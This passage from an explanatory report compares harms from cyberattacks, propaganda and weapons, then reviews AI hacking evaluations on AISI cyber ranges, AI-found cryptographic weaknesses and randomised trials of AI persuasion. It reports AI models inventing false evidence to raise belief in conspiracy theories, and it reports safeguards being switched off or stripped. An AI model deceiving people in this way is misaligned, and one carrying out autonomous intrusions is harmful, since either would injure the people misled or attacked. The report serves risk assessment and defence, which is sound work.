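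CrowdStrike, a security company, caused similar disruption by accident. On July 19, 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, 17 times the estimate for NotPetya in Ukraine. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* (2024), but airlines and hospitals were among those affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This protected computers that hadn't yet installed it, but people had to repair many of the others in person.

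CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected software was online again by July 29. Recovery was fairly quick because the data were still on the disks. NotPetya deliberately exploited the habit of installing a supplier's updates everywhere at once, and the CrowdStrike failure spread by accident through the same habit. Delaying updates would have limited both, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer. The same dilemma arose with the November 2026 outages, which were linked to hurried patching.

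### Propaganda with and without violence

Before the 2016 American presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, compared the survey answers of 1,496 Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. About 32 million Americans may have had at least one of the Russian posts in their feeds, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, and most of those Republicans presumably supported Donald Trump already. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed had four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

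Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's opinions or votes. They estimated that the posts reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that range is slightly above his winning margin in Wisconsin and further above his margins in Michigan and Pennsylvania, the other two states that decided the election. But the estimate is for Twitter users, who were only about a fifth of American adults, so any effect on the whole vote was probably smaller. The study wasn't an experiment, and it didn't cover other platforms or the release of hacked emails. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have done the most harm by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust their elections.

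Propaganda has also accompanied mass murder. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killers and sometimes named people to hunt down. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts explained about 10% of participation in the violence. The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed convicted killers, thought radio's effect was smaller and depended on other conditions. Most of the men he interviewed had joined after someone recruited them face to face.

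Even 10% would be about 50,000 people, so neither side disputes that propaganda can be dangerous. On both accounts, the broadcasts worked alongside soldiers, militias and local officials who were already organising the killing. Twitter users in 2016 had no such people organising them in person. The genocide ended when a rebel army defeated the government, and corrections to the broadcasts played little part.

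### Poison and disease

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars and its own production facilities when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that 13 people died and more than 5,500 were injured. Sarin doesn't spread from person to person as an infection does, so the number of victims depended on how much the cult released and how many people were nearby.

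Aum's biological programme, the largest that investigators have found outside a government, apparently harmed nobody. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult made an estimated 450 tonnes of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. A member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult's later anthrax attacks used a harmless vaccine strain, and its homemade sprayer worked badly.

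Several things went wrong, so the right bacteria would probably not have been enough. The head of the programme had studied virology but had little experience growing bacteria. Richard Danzig, who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that bacteria require "a hands-on feel", unlike chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe. The cult also avoided buying microbes from official collections, apparently for fear that the police could trace the purchase. Bleek nevertheless warns against taking too much comfort from one unusually clumsy group. Neighbours had complained about the smell from the anthrax production, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack.

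COVID-19 shows how much harm a disease can do once it spreads between people. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than the ten million Sotala uses to define a global catastrophe. The virus killed a small proportion of those it infected, but almost nobody was immune and infected people could pass it on before they felt ill. Vaccines reached the first patients within a year after scientists published the virus's genome, and they greatly reduced deaths but did not stop transmission. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. Either way, it is evidence of how vulnerable society is to a pathogen, but not of how easily an attacker could make one.

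### Comparing the domains

| Event | Deaths | Cost or other measure of scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid attack, 2015 | None known | 225,000 customers without power | Six hours for power, over two months for normal operation |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None known | About $10 billion | Ten days at Maersk, over a month at TNT |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | None confirmed | $3.1 billion for UnitedHealth's response that year | Nine months, but the data theft is permanent |
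| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None confirmed | $5.4 billion for large American companies, by the insurer Parametrix's estimate | Ten days for 99% of the software |
| Russian Twitter campaign, 2016 | None known | No measurable effect on votes | Some distrust of elections remains |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | At least 500,000, with radio's share in dispute | Perhaps 50,000 participants because of radio | Irreversible |
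| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13 | More than 5,500 injured | Trains soon ran again, but some injuries are lasting |
| COVID-19 | 14.9 million in two years | Over $12 trillion in lost output, by the International Monetary Fund's estimate | More than three years until the official emergency ended |

COVID-19 killed far more people and cost far more than anything else in the table. It killed over a million times as many people as the Tokyo attack and cost about 1,200 times as much as NotPetya. The physical domain therefore has the highest demonstrated potential for harm, although the grid attacks show that some physical harm is brief.

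Digital failures have been frequent and expensive, but organisations could usually restore their systems from backups, by hand or by rebuilding them. The zeros for deaths may be misleading, because when a hospital's computers fail, a death caused by a delayed operation is hard to tell apart from other deaths. Hannah Neprash and two other health economists compared death rates during ransomware attacks with those at other times, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 older American hospital patients from 2016 to 2021.

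Persuasion is the hardest route to rank. Lost public trust can't be restored from a backup as data can, and the same kind of message can have almost no effect in one country and contribute to killings in another.

### What history cannot show

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), some senior American figures predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on that scale happened. This suggests that few people were trying, but it is weaker evidence that a serious attempt would fail. Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol or to use anthrax: Aum's and the American anthrax letters of 2001. Neither caused mass casualties, but if each such attempt had a one-in-three chance of doing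 so, both would still fail 44% of the time.

The attackers' skill was limited too. Sandworm spent fourteen months learning to operate Ukraine's grid, then entered network addresses in the wrong order in its next attack. An AI that learned faster or checked its work more carefully might escape part of Maschmeyer's trade-off, and people have since used AI to run intrusions. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) argues that Maschmeyer's assessment ignored several key factors even for human hackers. Maschmeyer also mainly asked whether cyberattacks help states achieve their aims. By that standard NotPetya largely failed, because it didn't stop Ukraine moving closer to the European Union, but its victims still lost $10 billion.

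Many attackers could have done more harm than they chose to. Governments that can damage a rival's power stations have reason to fear the same in return. After NotPetya, the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and charged six of its military intelligence officers. Fear of the police kept Aum away from the most reliable suppliers of bacteria. Such threats might do little to deter an AI that nobody could identify or punish, or a person who expected to die in the attack.

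## What tests of AI hacking ability have found

Sandworm's hackers spent most of the nineteen months before Ukraine's 2015 blackout learning how the grid's controls worked. If an AI could do the same work in days, past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers have tried to measure how much of an intrusion a model can carry out by itself.

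### Puzzles, real flaws and simulated networks

The simplest test is a puzzle called capture the flag, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its puzzles into four levels. The easiest suit people in technical jobs who know little about security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model solved the hardest puzzles 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

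These puzzles test skills one at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many computers without knowing whether there is a way in.

Other tests use flaws that people have already found in real software. CyberGym contains 1,507 of them. The model reads a description of each flaw and has to write code that crashes the program, and the attempt counts only if the same code doesn't crash the corrected version. ExploitBench, which is harder, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how close the model gets to running arbitrary code there. Because both tests describe the flaw to the model, they measure how well it can exploit a flaw but provide little evidence of whether it could find one.

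The most elaborate tests are simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A model has to carry out a long plan, recover from its mistakes and use what it learns on one computer to get into the next.

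But The Last Ones has no security staff to defend it, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee into opening an attachment.

These tests lack defenders, so what a score implies about a real attack depends on whether anyone would notice the failed attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts. If nobody notices the failures, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure prompts a security team to disconnect the network, the chance stays at 30%. Some published scores assume many attempts. OpenAI, for example, counts one of its own simulated networks as solved if the model succeeds once in sixteen tries.

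### The leap claimed for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model with the 73% score, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

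That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

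Epoch AI also explained why the sceptics had seen so little difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were too easy, so both models scored near the maximum. A gap appeared once researchers built harder tests.

The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model discovered no new kinds of flaw. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations taking part, and they would probably have found more flaws with an older model too if they had searched that hard. To separate the effect of the newer model from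 that of the extra searching, somebody would have to give an old model and a new one the same code and budget.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closer to a fair comparison, because they had reportedly already scanned their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and may have had hardly any flaws left, in which case the result is weak evidence of how good either generation of models is.

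Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at this work mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That could matter a good deal, because a volunteer who receives fifty reports a week, forty of them wrong, may stop reading them.

The jump in exploitation is more worrying because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. The benchmarks show that models are getting better at attacking, but that isn't enough to tell how the balance between offence and defence is moving.

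### From a weak network to a hardened one

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended one.

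AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate sections for offices, administrators and researchers, and it has automated protection against intruders. The designers spent five months on it and deliberately left no way in. The model's task was to gain administrator control of the research section.

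AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Both models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

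AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer," according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, though it gave them no passwords. The computers lacked the latest security updates, one of the protections built into Windows was off, and nobody was there to respond to an alarm. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

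In other ways a real network may be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no careless users or forgotten old machines, and Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many real companies' networks. A real security team may also be off duty during an attack. Either model, working at its median speed, could have started on a Friday evening and finished before anybody came in on Monday.

According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might do better with a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide. The current version of Zero Energy can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one, except by speed and cost. AISI plans to make the next version harder, with one starting point inside the network and one outside, and to test other companies' models.

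Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first limited the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

### Reaching industrial equipment

An intruder who takes over a research network can steal secrets. To cause physical damage, the intruder usually has to reach an industrial control system too. AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates a seven-step attack on such a system.

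Mythos Preview failed this test in April, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed it too. Both got stuck on the ordinary computers between an intruder and the control system, so, as AISI pointed out, the attempts did not test how they would have handled the industrial part. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview later completed the whole range in three of ten attempts, while no other model AISI had tried by then had completed it.

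So an AI has moved from office computers to industrial controls, in a simulation without defenders. It's harder to say what this means for a real power station, because equipment differs from site to site and an attacker with no copy to practise on has to get everything right the first time. A seven-step simulation is too short to show how quickly an AI could learn to run an unfamiliar plant. Completing the range also doesn't show how long the damage would last, which depends partly on whether staff can still work the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

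### Why a lag of six or seven months matters

A developer that restricts a dangerous model gains time only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

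In July, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.3's predecessor matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on simulated networks. Epoch AI used other tests and a newer model, so its slightly higher figure doesn't mean the lag has grown.

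AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use closed models during this period to find and repair the flaws that open-weight models will soon be able to exploit. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

At the beginning of September 2026, OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear around March or April 2027. Fakti.bg reports that AISI also thinks one may appear in 2027. But AISI warns that it can't predict from its measurements whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

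Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

In June the security writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that restricting Mythos Preview had become pointless. He agreed with the intelligence agencies that it is too late to keep such hacking abilities away from attackers. He is right that no company can do so for long, but a delay of a few months is still useful if defenders take advantage of it. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed disclosed more than three times as many serious flaws in May as in a typical month of 2025.

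But finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches their computers, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 29 in which GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. A browser that updates itself may come close to that, but a hospital scanner that runs the same software for a decade will not, and seven months' warning is of little use to an owner who can't install the fix.

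### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a message or software update is genuine, is even harder to replace, and it is very widely shared. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that relies on it, even if the programmers made no mistakes, whereas a programming mistake in one bank's app leaves other banks' customers safe. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update, but no single company could withdraw an encryption method that thousands of suppliers have built into their products.

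AI systems began to find weaknesses of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. The attacks targeted HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

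A more serious announcement followed on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and are not publishing their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which covers newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

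Outsiders can't tell how bad the weaknesses are, because the companies haven't said which methods they affect or how much computing power an attack would take. Indirect evidence suggests they are serious. Two rival companies found them independently, and the NCSC's technical director, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The article also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, asked both companies to confine this research to small teams working closely with it. The strongest evidence may be that Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

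Most organisations will take much longer. Some cryptography is built into chips and other hardware that owners can't easily update, so they may have to buy new equipment. The NCSC's timetable gives large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. If open-weight models could find the same weaknesses about six months after the closed ones, attackers would have them years before that date. However, Epoch AI and AISI measured the lag on hacking tasks, and it may differ for original mathematics.

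Replacing old encryption also comes too late to protect some secrets. The NSA says that attackers are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New cryptography can protect future messages, but not a medical record or diplomatic cable that somebody has already copied.

The cryptographer Matthew Green nevertheless thought in July that AI had become good at codebreaking at an ideal time. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said the world is already moving to post-quantum methods, so AI can attack the new methods before everybody depends on them. HAWK is a good example because it is a proposal, and a weakness in a proposal does far less harm than one in a method that a billion phones already use.

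Green's optimism depends on AI not undermining the replacements too. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the American post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts said it falls far short of breaking either standard. Even so, the NSA wants new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power for its owners to change the cryptography again.

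## What randomised trials of AI persuasion have found

An intruder who can't find a flaw in a network may still get in by deceiving someone who has the password. Persuasion could also help an attacker swing an election, start a panic or recruit accomplices. Researchers can't ethically test most of this directly, so they usually pay people to discuss a subject with an AI that is trying to change their minds.

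Most of these trials have the same design. Each participant rates a belief, for example by scoring their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with an AI that argues for one side or one that chats about something unrelated, and afterwards they rate the belief again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so any difference in their later ratings is probably due to the argument. Some researchers also contact the same people weeks or months later to see how much of the change lasted.

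The result is an average, so it doesn't show how much the effect varied between people. An average shift of ten points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that nine people in ten didn't move and the tenth went from one end of the scale to the other. The second pattern would be much more useful to a criminal who needs to persuade only one bank clerk to break the rules.

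Randomised trials have thoroughly tested only the claim that AI is as persuasive as a skilled human. People who cite these trials often conflate that claim with two others: that AI can influence large numbers of people, and that it can strongly influence one key person.

### From points on a scale to votes

About two months before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). According to PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average effect at 2 to 3 points in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They think political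 advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many votes a campaign could gain from a chatbot:

1. Suppose voters' preferences covered the scale evenly, everybody moved 2.5 points towards Harris, and everybody voted for the candidate they preferred. Then 2.5% of voters would cross the midpoint and change sides. Real voters cluster near the two ends, so fewer should cross. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote, and the share choosing Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after a conversation with her chatbot.
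2. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterms, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. Assume that these all concerned one race, that each was with a different voter, and that voters responded as the volunteers did. The campaign would gain about 750 supporters.
3. Assume the election is a month away and a third of the effect lasts that long. About 250 supporters remain.
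4. Assume they all vote as they said they would. If every one of them would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin changes by about 500 votes.

Few elections are close enough for 500 votes to matter, although George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The opposing campaign may also use a chatbot, which could offset any votes gained.

The third assumption is less certain than it looks. Lin and colleagues got the figure of "a third" by measuring how closely each person's change of preference after a month followed their immediate change. When they compared the two groups directly, most of the differences remaining after a month were too small to distinguish from zero.

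Chatbots had larger effects in the team's trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles than in the United States. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that roughly one person in ten switched their vote in Canada and Poland, compared with one in 25 in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In Canada, the share who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 percentage points after a conversation with the chatbot supporting him, and the share for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7 after a conversation with his. Effects on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs also reached double digits. Most Americans had probably heard nearly everything about Trump by 2024, so a few minutes of argument had less effect on them.

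The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A hidden attempt might work better because people would be less wary, or worse because they would pay less attention.

### Why some models persuade better than others

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models, covering 707 issues in total. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. The conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

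The researchers then varied the models and their instructions.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several possible replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
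| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do less to hinder propagandists than to hinder hackers.

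The main thing the persuasive models had in common was that they made more factual claims. Each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the versions tested. Many of the claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up produced more false claims and no more persuasion. Models may simply start making false claims when they run out of true ones. The team estimated that a model combining every advantage would move people by 16 points, or 26 if they had initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

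*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, sex, education, job status, ethnicity and politics. When GPT-4 with this information and a human without it weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the information did about as well as a human.

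That seemed to show that personal data made the difference, as the paper originally reported. In September 2026 the team published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data could still help an attacker decide whom to approach or pose convincingly as a colleague, which none of these trials tested.

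### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against stronger opponents than ordinary online volunteers. They ran a tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 online workers, and recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. The people to be persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

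| Who did the persuading | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
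| AI | None | About 12.9 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters. This suggests that its lead would shrink in a phone call, where nobody can listen to five times as many words in the same time, though the trial covered only text.

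The experiment favoured the AI in other ways. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Everyone talked to a stranger, whereas much real persuasion comes from friends, doctors and colleagues. Even so, world-class debaters who had weeks to prepare for ten issues could at best match a slowed-down AI that can argue about any issue.

In another test by the same team, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

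Both effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers went back to 2,782 people who had discussed political issues five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also vanished.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a trial published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A short conversation with GPT-4 reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. People who believe a conspiracy theory often know far more about it than their friends do, so a model that can answer each detail has an unusual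 advantage.

Chatbots can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories even if those people aren't in awe of AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues also worked when participants thought the AI was a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeeded despite people seeing them as AI.

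The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told the AI to argue either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had almost the same effects. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

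Participants couldn't tell that they were hearing falsehoods. They rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than the one that debunked them, and it increased their trust in AI more.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Sometimes it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. It could still mislead people by choosing true statements that supported a false conclusion, which is harder for a fact-checker to catch than a false statement.

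Newer models differed widely when they were told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but a propagandist can use a different model or strip the safeguards from an open-weight one.

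In the laboratory, the damage was reversed by a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims. Participants then believed the theory less than they had at the start. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. Outside a laboratory, nobody arranges for people to receive such a correction straight after being misled.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The AI's arguments against a conspiracy theory reduced the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while its arguments for one raised that share by at most 9 points with any model. If this holds on real social media, false beliefs that people get from private conversations with AI may spread less than the shifts in belief suggest. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief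 warning read just before the conversation can also help.

### Can AI move masses of people?

The simplest argument that it can't is that most people won't listen. Volunteers in these trials were paid to talk about politics for about ten minutes, whereas the Democratic firm's 3 million texts produced a conversation only about 1.2% of the time. In the example above, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the gain from 250 votes to 500, but persuading all 3 million recipients to have the conversation would raise it to about 21,000. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue in their 2026 trial of expert persuaders that people vary much more in how often they see a message than messages vary in how persuasive they are. Similarly, most Twitter users in 2016 saw few of the Russian posts among a great many others.

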